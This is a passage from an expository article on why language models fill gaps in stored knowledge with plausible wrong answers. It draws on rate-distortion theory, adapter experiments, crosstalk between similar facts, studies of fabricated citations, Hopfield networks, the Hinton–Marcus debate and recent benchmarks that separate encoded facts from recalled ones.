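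Lossy storage has a smaller advantage for facts with many possible values. For the same error rate, it saves at most h₂(D) bits per fact, which is never more than 1, compared with storing some facts exactly and the rest not at all. One bit is almost a third of what a random digit requires, but a birthday requires log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits. If only exact answers count, a memory for birthdays therefore loses little by storing some of them completely and omitting the rest.

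### Errors on seen and unseen facts

Wang and colleagues use this formula to separate two causes of wrong answers. Suppose there are N possible questions, a model has seen the answers to M of them in training, and its memory holds B bits. If δ(r) is the lowest distortion possible at r bits per fact, the share of wrong answers over all N questions is at least

(M/N) · δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) · (1 − 1/K)

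The first term is the error on facts that the model has seen but can't store precisely. The second is the error on facts it has never seen and can only guess. The proof is that a memory of B bits can carry at most B bits of information about the M answers, and returning them with distortion D requires at least M·R(D) bits, so R(D) can't be larger than B/M.

Their numerical example has 5,000 questions, ten possible answers and a memory of 160 bits, which all the seen facts share:

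| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Errors on seen facts | Errors on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1% | 89% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65% | 88% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 79% | 86% |

As the model is trained on more facts, its total error falls slightly, but the facts it was trained on become much less reliable. A benchmark that reports only overall accuracy would show a small improvement. More training data need not make those facts unreliable, though, because an ideal learner could always ignore some of them. In this example, it could store 48 facts exactly and leave out the rest.

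The bound underestimates the memory a language model needs. It assumes the best possible code, and it counts the memory for the answers but not for recording which questions they belong to. A language model has to store both names and values. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* mentions a similar limit on the memory needed to tell true statements from false ones, which matters for models that have to judge claims as well as complete them.

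### Adding random facts to existing models

To look for the predicted pattern in real models, Wang and colleagues taught existing language models to match random names with random digits. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a LoRA adapter, a set of small added matrices whose rank determines how many weights it has. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on two sentences per fact, ten times each, and measured how often it gave the wrong digit for a name it had seen. Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

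| Facts | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 2,048 | 12% | 5% | 3% |
| 8,192 | 70% | 38% | 11% |
| 28,672 | 88% | 86% | 71% |

Errors rose as the number of facts grew, but larger adapters could hold more facts before errors rose. Three other models, of 30 to 32 billion parameters, followed the same pattern at rank 16. When ten questions depended on one underlying fact, the models could handle more questions before errors became common. With 8,192 questions, the error was 9%, compared with 45% when every question had its own random answer.

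A DeepSeek model that had learned 8,192 facts recalled them less reliably when the questions were reworded. It gave the wrong digit for 33% of questions phrased much as in training, 57% of paraphrased questions and 63% of questions that expressed the relation differently. For names it had never seen, it was wrong about 90% of the time, roughly what guessing a digit would produce. The model had therefore retained something about many facts that it couldn't reliably recall. Weak storage could explain this, but so could facts that are stored strongly but tied to one wording.

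The errors in this experiment probably reflect how many facts an adapter can learn in 20 exposures to each, given the crosstalk and forgetting that training involves, rather than how many it could hold in principle. Going by the dimensions of Qwen3-8B, even the rank-4 adapter has about three million weights, while 8,192 random digits contain only 27,000 bits. That is about a hundredth of a bit per weight, far below the two bits that other networks reach.

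Average error also can't show whether the storage is lossy. If 38% of answers are wrong, the model may have stored every fact imprecisely, or it may have stored a bit more than half of them perfectly and lost the others. Retraining the model from different random starting points could help tell these apart for a single fact, and so could checking the probability it gives to the right digit when it answers wrongly.

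Wang and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They treat the adapter's rank as a rough stand-in for memory, not as a measure of B, and don't claim that language models use an ideal code. Their facts are completely random, whereas real facts are partly predictable from one another. The bound also leaves out other sources of false answers, such as outdated or contradictory training text and the way a model chooses its words.

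### Dividing the space between frequent and rare facts

The bound weights all facts equally, but people ask about some far more often than others. The same formula can show how a memory should divide its space when demand is uneven. The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from Wang and colleagues or a measurement of any model.

Let p be the frequency of a fact, and suppose that questions about it are as frequent as mentions of it. Let λ be the price of storage, which is the reduction in average error that an extra bit has to achieve to be worth its space. A larger memory has a lower price. The best distortion for each fact minimises

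p·D + λ·R(D)

The slope of R(D) is −log₂[(1 − D)(K − 1)/D]. Setting the slope of the whole expression to zero gives p/λ = log₂[(1 − D)(K − 1)/D], and solving for D gives

D = (K − 1) / (K − 1 + 2^(p/λ))

The term 2^(p/λ) is how many times more likely the memory is to return the right value than any particular wrong one. For K = 10, the formula gives the following results, shown alongside those for a memory that must store each fact either completely or not at all. At the same λ, the all-or-nothing memory stores a fact only if p/λ is above 3.32/0.9 = 3.7.

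| p/λ | Bits for the fact | Errors with the best lossy code | Errors if stored whole or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 1.9 | 22% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 53% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.04 | 82% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.0003 | 89% | 90% |

A fact that appears a tenth as often gets far less than a tenth of the space. When p/λ falls from 10 to 1, the fact's share drops from about 3.2 bits to 0.04, and its error rate rises from 1% to 82%. The memory keeps a weak trace of the fact, so it returns the right digit 18% of the time, compared with 9% for each wrong digit. For a fact ten times rarer again, the answer is almost a pure guess.

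Halving λ, the reduction in expected error needed to justify storing one more bit, improves recall of a rare fact only modestly. The fact with p/λ = 1 moves to 2 and gets 0.24 bits instead of 0.04, but its error rate falls only from 82% to 69%. Reducing the error rate to 1% would require λ to fall to a tenth of its original value.

Trained networks don't necessarily divide their space this way. Gradient descent doesn't search for the best code, and the trace of a rare fact fades between exposures. Training also minimises loss rather than the number of wrong answers, which changes the ideal solution. The first bit stored about a fact then reduces loss no more than the last. Gu and colleagues' argument for their threshold therefore implies that a network that minimised average loss perfectly would store the most frequent facts in full and nothing about facts below some cut-off in frequency.

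Experiments confirm that frequent facts displace rare ones, but they don't show which of these two patterns a large model follows. When Lu and colleagues trained models on two unrelated kinds of fact and showed them one kind more often, the models recalled that kind better and the other worse. Models that learned easy and hard facts together memorised more of the hard ones and fewer of the easy ones than models with half as many parameters that learned only one kind each.

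A network can recall a fact that is rare relative to others if it has enough room and the fact is repeated enough. Basareh and colleagues also trained networks on up to 12,480 facts whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks about as wide as those used for equally frequent facts recalled them all, including the rarest. But even the rarest fact appeared in every training step, up to 40,000 times in total, far more than a fact that occurs only once in the data would appear in ordinary pretraining.

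## Why the gap is filled with an answer of the right kind

A language model has to produce a next token whether or not its weights hold a usable trace of the fact. After "Boris was born in", what the model has learned about the birthplace relation makes city names far more probable than other words, and some cities more probable than others. A model's prior over answers is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible values when it has learned the relation but nothing specific about the subject. For an obscure subject, the model reconstructs the answer from this prior, any remaining trace of the fact, and crosstalk from other facts.

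### Relations before individuals

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues found that a small transformer learned the prior before the facts. They trained it on invented biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's and measured its loss on values such as a person's birthplace, in sentences whose wording it had not seen used for that person.

They compared this loss with a baseline, the lowest loss a model can reach using how common each value is, without information about any individual. With 200 equally common birth cities, for example, the baseline is ln 200, or about 5.3. A model can go below the baseline only by storing something about particular people.

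Training had three phases. In a very short first phase, the model learned how common each value was and reached the baseline loss. The loss then stayed there for a period almost proportional to the number of people. The model started to connect names with values only after this plateau. The same phases appeared with different learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes, and in networks that use recurrence instead of attention.

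During the plateau, the model develops the attention that carries information from a person's name to the position where it must give the answer. Until then, the corrections for a wrong answer spread over irrelevant words and barely reach the name. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by saving a model's attention patterns at several points in training and imposing them on a new model. The new model had no plateau when it was given patterns saved after the first model's plateau. Patterns from the first phase worked worse than those of an untrained model, probably because attention at that stage goes to the words that express the relation rather than to the name.

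Nichani and colleagues proved that a stage of this kind occurs in a simplified one-layer transformer, assuming orthogonal embeddings, equally frequent facts and many more subjects than relations. At some point in training, the model's probabilities almost exactly match the distribution of answers for the relation, whatever the subject. Asked for the capital of France, it would name the capital of a random country. This happens because each relation appears in training more often than each subject. With 1,000 subjects and 10 relations, each relation appears in one example in ten and each subject in one in a thousand, so the weights for a relation receive a hundred times as many corrections as the weights for a subject.

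The experiment used 4 relations with 8 possible answers each. The loss started near ln 32, or about 3.5, which corresponds to all 32 answers being equally probable. It fell to ln 8, about 2.1, when the model had learned which eight answers suit the question, and stayed there for a while before falling to zero. The experiment had only 16 subjects, but the proof requires at least 128 for these settings, so this plateau doesn't seem to depend on the theorem's exact conditions.

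Both studies trained small models on artificial facts. In ordinary text, some people appear far more often than others, which changes the timing of learning. When Zucchet and colleagues made the frequencies unequal, the plateau became shorter, presumably because the attention patterns the model develops for frequent people also work for everyone else. But the model learned facts about the least frequent people more slowly. A large language model probably learns how to answer questions about birthplaces early, from people who are mentioned often. For a person mentioned only two or three times, it may still be at the relation-only stage when training ends.

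### A weak trace against a common answer

Even when a trace exists, the prior can outweigh it. Suppose Boris was born in city D but belongs to a group in which 40% of people were born in city A, 30% in B, 20% in C and 10% in D. A trace of strength s adds s to the score of the right answer, which multiplies its odds by eˢ. With s = 1, the odds of D rise from 1:9 to about 2.7:9.

| City | Prior | With a trace of strength 1 |
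|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 34% |
| B | 30% | 26% |
| C | 20% | 17% |
| D (correct) | 10% | 23% |

The trace has more than doubled the probability of the right city, but the model still answers A. If the system samples its answers in proportion to these probabilities, as many chat products do, it will name different cities on different occasions and be right 23% of the time. To make D the most probable answer, the trace must satisfy

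s > ln(p_max / p_right)

where p_max is the prior probability of the most common answer and p_right that of the correct one. For D this is ln 4, or about 1.4. Someone born in A needs no trace at all. If everyone in the group has a trace of the same strength and the model always gives the most probable city, the results are as follows.

| Strength of every trace | People it gets right | Share of the group |
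|---|---|---|
| 0 | those born in A | 40% |
| 0.5 | those born in A or B | 70% |
| 1 | those born in A, B or C | 90% |
| 1.5 | everyone | 100% |

Every wrong answer in this table is A. The calculation therefore predicts that as traces weaken, a model will lose unusual values first and replace them with common ones.

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, damaged eight models in seven ways, including random noise, pruning and quantization, and recorded which correct answers lasted longest. For questions about the capitals of countries, answers lasted longer if the country and its capital appeared together more often in a large public training corpus (median correlation 0.42). Answers also lasted longer for frequently mentioned capitals when the countries were of similar frequency (partial correlations of 0.48 to 0.70), but the country's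 frequency made little difference among capitals of similar frequency (−0.22 to 0.18). When a damaged model named the wrong capital, the city it named was more common than the correct one in 62–100% of cases, although they had not planned this analysis in advance.

These results may explain why Wu and colleagues, in the compression tests described earlier, found that obscure subjects kept a larger share of their correct answers than popular ones. They grouped questions by the popularity of the subject, but the frequency of the answer seems to matter more. But these results don't show that common answers have stronger traces. In the four-city example, all traces are equally strong, and the answers for people born in A stay correct after the damage only because the model would have answered A anyway.

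A weak trace can also be enough for a coarse answer but not a precise one. Suppose C and D are in the same country, and A and B are each in a different one. Before the trace, the country of C and D has a probability of 30%, less than the 40% for A's country. With the trace, it has 17% + 23% = 40%, compared with 34% for A's country. If the model answers from these totals, it will name the right country but the wrong city. In the same way, it could get the decade right but the year wrong.

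Accuracy also depends on how much help the question gives. Wang and Bagci asked the same questions with and without answer options. As damage increased, accuracy fell about 1.45 times as fast when the model had to write the answer, even when they ignored formatting errors. A list of options removes most of the competing answers, so the correct answer needs a smaller lead over those that remain.

### Answers borrowed from similar subjects

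A model's guess about a person depends on the person as well as the relation, because crosstalk between stored facts grows with the overlap between their cues. If similar people have similar cues, their answers add together in the guess.

Kirsten Holm, an invented Danish botanist, was born in Odense, and the memory stores her birthplace at strength 1. It also stores the birthplaces of twenty better-known Danes, each at strength 3, and each of their cues overlaps with hers by 0.1. Twelve of them were born in Copenhagen, five in Aarhus and three in Aalborg.

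| City | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 12 × 0.1 × 3 | 3.6 |
| Aarhus | 5 × 0.1 × 3 | 1.5 |
| Odense (correct) | her own trace | 1.0 |
| Aalborg | 3 × 0.1 × 3 | 0.9 |

The memory returns Copenhagen. The sum has the same effect as a rule that people with Danish names tend to come from Danish cities, though the memory contains no such rule. If the memory had no trace of Holm at all, Copenhagen would be a sensible guess, and Denmark would be the right answer for her country of birth.

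Much of this similarity can come from the name. Names that sound alike usually share some of their spelling, and tokenizers often split rare names into fragments, so "Holm" may share pieces with other Scandinavian surnames. A model can therefore guess a person's nationality, language or religion even if that person never appeared in its training text.

For arbitrary facts, the neighbours don't agree, so their contributions don't add up on any one answer. If the same twenty people all have different birthdays, each date scores only 0.3 for Holm, and a trace of 0.4 would be enough to recall her own. But if her birthday has left no trace, the highest-scoring date belongs to someone else and is almost certainly wrong.

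Zucchet and colleagues observed something similar when they tested their models on invented people who had not appeared in training. The best prediction for a stranger is the general distribution of values, and the models came close to it during the plateau. Once they started learning individual facts, they also gave high probabilities to particular wrong values for strangers, although they were less confident than about people they had seen. A model that has learned many individuals can therefore make worse predictions about a stranger than it did before it had learned any. Crosstalk would explain this, since a new name resembles some stored names by chance and the spillover grows as their traces grow.

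A single neighbour can cause an error if its cue is very similar and its trace is strong. When a frequent fact displaces a rarer one in this way, researchers call it knowledge overshadowing. Suppose two people are called Anna Keller. One is a footballer whose birthplace is stated 1,000 times in the training text, and the other is a chemist whose birthplace is stated 10 times. Their traces have strengths of 13.8 and 7.9 by the approximate rule for trace growth given earlier.

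If the shared name makes their cues overlap by 0.8, a question about the chemist gives the footballer's birthplace a score of 0.8 × 13.8 = 11.0, while the chemist's own birthplace scores only 7.9. A question about the footballer returns the right birthplace, which scores 13.8 against 6.3 for the chemist's. More detail about the chemist might reduce the overlap to 0.5. The footballer's birthplace would then score 6.9, and the memory would return the chemist's. The experiment described earlier, with 50 pairs of invented people, found the same tendency in language models.

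### Conflicting answers in one matrix

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, found evidence that right and wrong answers to the same question can coexist in a model's weights. They used rank reduction, which splits a matrix into a sum of outer products, keeps the largest and deletes the rest. Doing this to a single matrix in a late feed-forward layer of GPT-J raised the model's accuracy on a set of Wikipedia facts from 13.3% to 24.1%, without further training. For most of the recovered facts, the subject and answer seldom appear together in GPT-J's training text.

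They then reversed the procedure and kept only the small components. On the questions whose answers rank reduction had corrected, the small components alone produced either a wrong answer of the right type or a common word such as "of". The unmodified model had mostly answered these questions with common words.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the components give conflicting answers, which cancel out and leave a generic word on top. Invented scores for one of their test questions, the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, show how this could happen:

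| Possible next word | Large components | Small components | Whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| French (correct) | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| English | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| the | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Each set of components on its own favours a language, but the sum favours "the".

The experiment supports the idea that weakly learned facts can be present but outscored. It is less direct evidence about plausible errors, because the complete model usually produced a word of the wrong kind. GPT-J is also an old model that continues text and was not trained as an assistant. Llama 2 gained much less, rising from 35.6% to 37.6%, and GPT-J gained nothing on a second set of factual questions. The method also involves searching for the layer and the amount of reduction that help most.

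Small components can hold facts as well as noise. *Beyond Variance* (2026) reports that standard rank reduction preserves a model's grammar but loses factual recall. Deleting small components from one well-chosen matrix can help the model recall a fact, but deleting them across more of the model removes facts along with the noise.

### How errors add up in a reference

Many answers contain several details, and each one is another chance to choose a plausible value over the correct one. Suppose an answer has six details, each of which is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all six are right is

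0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

On average 4.8 of the six details are right, so most of the wrong answers look convincing. It matters that the errors are independent. If a model instead knew 80% of records perfectly and got every detail of the others wrong, each detail and the whole answer would both be right 80% of the time.

Bibliographic references are a good test because each has several fields that anyone can check. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, without search access, for five recent papers on each of twenty topics in computer science, and told it to leave a field blank if it was unsure. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but contained errors, and 17 matched no known paper. If the seven requested fields were independent and equally reliable, each would have to be correct about 76% of the time for 15% of references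 to be entirely correct.

Accuracy rose with a paper's citation count, which Niimi used as a rough measure of how often its details appear in training text. He scored each reference 0 if it was invented, 1 if it was partly wrong and 2 if it was correct. References to papers above the median of 818 citations averaged 1.25, and the rest averaged 0.73. He also measured how similar the text of each generated record was to the real one, with identical texts scoring 1. Similarity rose by about 0.2 with each tenfold increase in citations. Accuracy began to improve noticeably at around 90 citations, and above about 1,200 the model reproduced records almost word for word.

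Titles and first authors became accurate at the lowest citation counts. Journal names and numbers needed far more citations, and accuracy on publication years hardly improved. One would expect this order if exposure matters, since people often mention a paper by its title and first author but give page numbers only in a full reference. A title is also partly predictable from the topic, while a volume number is close to arbitrary.

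Titles look more accurate partly because Niimi decided whether a paper existed mainly by matching its title. But *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern across earlier studies. Among references to real papers, titles were consistently the most accurate field and DOIs, the permanent identifiers of online papers, the least. Every model had difficulty with volume and page numbers.

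Niimi also reports that GPT-4.1, when asked for papers on a method of analysing customers, cited an article that doesn't exist. Two of its authors had written one real article, the start of its title matched that of another, and its journal matched that of a third. The rest of the title and the numbers matched nothing. Since a model writes a reference from left to right, each field depends on those before it. After a wrong author, the most probable title is one that suits that author, so one error makes the next more likely. This fits an analysis of papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, summarised in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, in which every fabricated reference had errors in several fields.

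The share of fabricated references varies widely between models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found that it ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two GPT-5 models gave far fewer references than the others for the same prompts, which may have helped them avoid doubtful ones. *GhostCite* (2026) tested thirteen models and found that the share of invalid references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Hunyuan. Figures from different studies aren't directly comparable, because researchers ask for references in different ways and disagree about how many errors make a reference fabricated.

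### Memory as inference

The idea that a distributed memory reconstructs its contents is much older than language models. In their 1986 chapter, Hinton and colleagues treated each active unit as a small feature of an item and each connection as a plausible inference from one feature to another. To recall an item, the network starts with some of the item's features, and the units influence one another until they settle into a stable pattern that violates fewer of these inferences than similar patterns would. Storing an item means changing the connections so that its pattern becomes stable, and the pattern exists in the network only while it is active.

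From this they concluded that remembering and plausibly reconstructing can't be cleanly separated. When a network recalls something that really occurred, the pattern is stable because the network adjusted its connections when the event happened. A confabulation is a pattern that never occurred but is stable because of adjustments the network made for several other patterns. Both are stable in the same way, so one can't tell from the recalled pattern alone which kind it is.

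Hopfield networks provide an exact example of such false stable states. Each unit has the value +1 or −1. The connection between two units is the sum, over all stored patterns, of the product of their two values. During recall, each unit takes the sign of its total input. Suppose the network has 100 units in four groups of 25 and stores three patterns:

| Group | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 | Majority |
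|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 25 units | + | + | + | + |
| Second 25 | + | + | − | + |
| Third 25 | + | − | + | + |
| Fourth 25 | + | − | − | − |

The majority pattern is also stable, although it was never stored. It matches each stored pattern on 75 units and differs on 25, so each stored pattern pushes every unit towards that pattern's value for the unit with a force of 75 − 25 = 50. Units in the first group receive 50 + 50 + 50 = 150, those in the second and third receive 50 + 50 − 50 = 50, and those in the fourth receive 50 − 50 − 50 = −50. (Units have no connection to themselves, which brings each total closer to zero by 3.) Every input has the same sign as the unit's current value, so nothing changes. If a cue starts the network close to this blend, the network will settle there and return an item made entirely of pieces of real ones.

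Niimi uses this idea to interpret errors in which GPT-4.1 mixed up highly cited papers with similar titles and authors. The comparison is loose, because a transformer computes each token in a fixed number of layers rather than running until it settles. But in both systems, connections adjusted for several items can together favour a combination that none of those items contained.

In *Semantic Cognition*, Rogers and McClelland (2003) applied the same approach to how children acquire concepts and how people with dementia lose them. They used a small network, designed by David Rumelhart, that learns the properties of plants and animals. The network first separates plants from animals, then birds from fish, and later one bird from another. Damage removes these distinctions in roughly the opposite order.

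The matrix memory shows why general properties should be learned first and lost last. Suppose it stores ten birds whose cues overlap by 0.5. All ten have wings, but only the canary is yellow. The canary's cue retrieves wings at full strength from its own trace and at half strength from each of the other nine, so wings score 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times the strength of a single trace.

| Strength of each trace | Score for "has wings" | Score for "is yellow" |
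|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (early in training) | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 (fully trained) | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 (after damage) | 2.75 | 0.5 |

If an answer needs a score of 1, the memory can produce the canary's wings even early in training and after the damage, but it can produce the canary's colour only when it is fully trained and intact. A rare fact in a language model is like the colour, and the type of its value is like the wings.

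Wang and Bagci compare their damaged language models with patients who have semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of words and things. These patients lose unfamiliar knowledge before familiar knowledge and the ability to name things before the ability to recognise them, and they increasingly give familiar answers in place of correct ones. The models showed all three tendencies. A model's abilities also failed in nearly the same order under four kinds of random damage (median correlation 0.90), which suggests that the order depends mostly on what the model had learned rather than how it was damaged. The pattern held for short answers but not reliably for longer tasks such as writing code.

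### Human memory and the dispute over mechanism

Hinton and colleagues pointed out that healthy people also reconstruct what they remember, and cited the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett. In work published in 1932, Bartlett had English readers retell a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", after various intervals. They kept the gist but shortened the story and replaced unfamiliar details with familiar ones of the same kind. Canoes became boats, for example, and seal hunting became fishing. These changes resemble a prior filling in for a weak trace.

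In a more controlled test, people study a list of words such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream" and later decide which words were on it. About 55% of the time, they accept "sleep", which was not on the list. Psychologists call this the Deese–Roediger–McDermott effect, after the researchers who developed the method.

Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, reproduced the effect without human participants or a model of human memory. They converted 24 published word lists into embeddings with a model designed for text search, then accepted any word whose similarity to the studied words exceeded a threshold. At a threshold that rejected every unrelated word, the system accepted 58.3% of the theme words missing from the lists. The embeddings of theme words like "sleep" lie among those of the words on their lists, so a test based on similarity tends to mistake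 them for studied words.

The close match between the two percentages is less impressive than it looks. The 58.3% rate is 14 words out of 24, so accepting two more or two fewer words would have changed it by about eight percentage points. The rate also depends on the threshold, although theme words remained more likely to pass than unrelated words over a wide range of settings. Barman and colleagues used an embedding model designed for sentences and haven't established whether other models would give the same rate.

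They also found that three embedding models with 384 to 1,024 dimensions had most of their variation in only about 16 dimensions. Random vectors in 16 dimensions typically overlap by 1/√16 = 0.25, compared with 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions. If the cues inside a language model are similarly concentrated, crosstalk between similar items will be much stronger than in calculations that assume random cues. But they measured embedding models made for search, not the internal activations of a system that answers questions.

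Geoffrey Hinton continues to argue that people and language models make the same kind of error. In a talk in Toronto, he said that hallucinations are really confabulations, and that people produce them all the time. He said that language models store no text, only weights, which they use to generate text. His example of human confabulation was the psychologist Gary Marcus's description of language models as making a pastiche of text from the web. In Hinton's view, Marcus was making up an account of how the systems work.

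Marcus, in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, replied that he had meant pastiche as an analogy, and that networks can regenerate long passages of training text even though they keep no copies. His main objection was that similar errors can have different causes. He also denied that the errors are so similar, because people rarely invent things wholesale, whereas ChatGPT had claimed that he owned a pet chicken called Henrietta. He suspected that the system had confused him with an illustrator named Gary who had worked on the book *Henrietta Gets a Nest*.

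Hinton's best argument is that reconstruction follows from the design of the memory. Any system, biological or artificial, that stores many items in the same connections and retrieves them by similarity will sometimes produce combinations it never encountered. The 1986 chapter made this argument long before language models existed, and their errors fit it well. Even Marcus's explanation of the chicken amounts to crosstalk between two people with the same first name.

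Marcus's best argument is that similar errors don't establish a common mechanism. This applies to the comparison with dementia and to the word lists, where a simple similarity test with no learning during the experiment came close to the human rate. The human examples also differ from the model's. Bartlett's readers altered a story they had read, and the people in the word-list experiments had studied closely related words, whereas the model that invented the chicken had probably never read anything about Marcus and a pet.

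Marcus and Hinton agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. In *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus writes that a language model's true and false statements come from the same process of statistical reconstruction, which is close to what Hinton and his co-authors said about distributed memories in general. Marcus adds that the models never check the result, and he wants systems that represent facts explicitly. The two disagree mainly about whether human recall includes a further step that detects when nothing specific has come to mind. Experiments on altered stories and word lists can't settle this, because every participant has something to remember. A better comparison would ask people and models about names that neither has encountered, and count how often each supplies a biography.

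## How well models recall rare facts, and whether the facts are missing or out of reach

When a model gives a plausible wrong answer, it may not have stored the right one in a usable form, or it may have stored it but failed to retrieve it for that question. The earliest studies of rare facts measured only how often models answered correctly, so their results can't distinguish between these two cases.

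### Accuracy and document counts

Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer, and compared those counts with the accuracy of early open models. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with ten such documents and more than 55% of those with 10,000. When fewer than five documents mentioned both, accuracy was unrelated to the number that mentioned only the subject or only the answer. Frequent mentions of a subject therefore seem to do little to help a model recall a fact about it that the training text rarely states.

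People who had the relevant Wikipedia text did best on questions about rare facts, as did models given the right paragraph, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. To test for cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, then trained a second one without the documents that matched a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many matching documents. The two models barely differed on questions about rare facts, because the first could hardly answer them either. The experiment shows that frequent statements of a fact help a model recall it, but reveals little about what a model retains from only a few.

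They also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts well. On questions with fewer than 100 matching documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. If this trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, although the paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ as the size needed for competitive accuracy. The largest BLOOM model is about 300 times the size of the smallest, and the higher estimate assumes the trend continues up to a model almost six million times the size of the largest.

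At about the same time, Alex Mallen and colleagues found a similar relationship between accuracy and page views of the subject's Wikipedia article, which are much easier to measure than document counts. Their benchmark, PopQA, supplied the questions for several experiments described earlier. But in a small model that Gottesman and colleagues trained on annotated Wikipedia text, accuracy followed the number of passages that mention both subject and answer more closely than it followed page views. They also tested the open model OLMo-2-1B, which correctly answered 74% of PopQA questions whose subject and answer often appear together, but only 13.9% of the whole set, most of which concerns rare facts.

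### Accuracy in 2026

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compares 201 models released up to mid-2026. Its author, Bojie Li, wrote or collected 1,400 questions about facts such as the year a museum opened, or a computer scientist's field and one of their papers or co-authors. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six reference models, which range from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question's tier depends on how far up this range a model has to be to answer it, and the seventh tier holds questions too hard for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tiers therefore rank questions by difficulty rather than by the measured frequency of the facts, although most of the harder questions concern people with few citations or subjects with few page views.

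| Model | All questions | Sixth tier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.8% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning first | 75.1% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 20.3% |

On the seventh tier, the leading models answered about 22–28% of questions correctly, and the median model about 8%. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

The results also suggest that a model needs repeated exposure to each fact, not just to its subject. Almost all texts about a famous bridge repeat its name, but few mention when it opened. For places and institutions with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47%. For those with articles in five editions or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%.

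Models do much better on another new benchmark, whose facts are less obscure. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, asked 32 models 1,094 questions on which sources disagree. Mother Teresa's birth date, for example, appears as both 26 and 27 August 1910. They found the disagreements in web pages that a standard quality filter would discard, but kept a question only if authoritative sources supported both answers, which excludes the rarest facts. GPT-5.5 gave at least one documented answer and no wrong ones on 97% of the questions, but it gave both answers on only 50%. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both on 52%.

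Whether models gave both answers depended mainly on how many pages stated the less common one. An increase of one standard deviation in that number was associated with 15 more complete answers per hundred questions. But a model that omits the second answer may still have stored it. In two cases that Pan and colleagues describe, a model gave both answers when it responded directly, but after reasoning it treated one as the consensus and left out the other.

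### Estimating a model's size from obscure facts

Li used the scores on the seven tiers to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models, since storing more facts takes more parameters. Among 93 open models of known size N, accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size:

accuracy ≈ 0.159 · log₁₀ N + constant

This line can also be used to estimate a model's size from its score. Li tested the method by leaving out each open model in turn and estimating its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.5, and the 90% range was a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. For GPT-5.5, which has an estimated size of 4.7 trillion parameters, that range is about 1.5 to 15 trillion.

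Two of the results suggest that models lack obscure facts because they don't have room to store them. The first comes from models that consist of many expert subnetworks and use only a few of them for each token. Their accuracy followed the total number of parameters more closely than the number in use, as expected if storage space is the limit. The second is that among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones were no more accurate than older ones of the same size. If the better training methods of those years had made more stored facts retrievable, accuracy at a given size should have risen.

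But a refusal scores no higher than a wrong answer. The estimated size of Claude Opus fell from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals. If newer open models also refuse more often, that could hide an improvement in recall. We also can't tell from the scores whether a model had stored the facts it got wrong, so a larger model may do better because it stores more or because it retrieves more of what it has stored.

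### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon and colleagues designed a benchmark to distinguish facts that are missing from a model from facts that are stored but out of reach. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models on each one with and without the original text. One of their examples is that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club.

The researchers tested whether a model had encoded a fact by giving it the 100 or so words of Wikipedia text that led up to the fact's value, such as the name of the venue where Oasis first played. In one task the model continued the text, and in the other it answered a question about the missing value. They then tested whether the model could recall the fact by asking four questions without the text. Two asked for the value, and two ran in reverse, asking which band first played at the Boardwalk. The model answered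 each task and question eight times, and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were right. The researchers counted a fact as encoded if the model passed either task with the text, and as recalled only if it passed all four questions.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 26–34%. Smaller models had encoded far fewer. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while a growing share of the remaining errors involved facts the model had encoded but couldn't recall.

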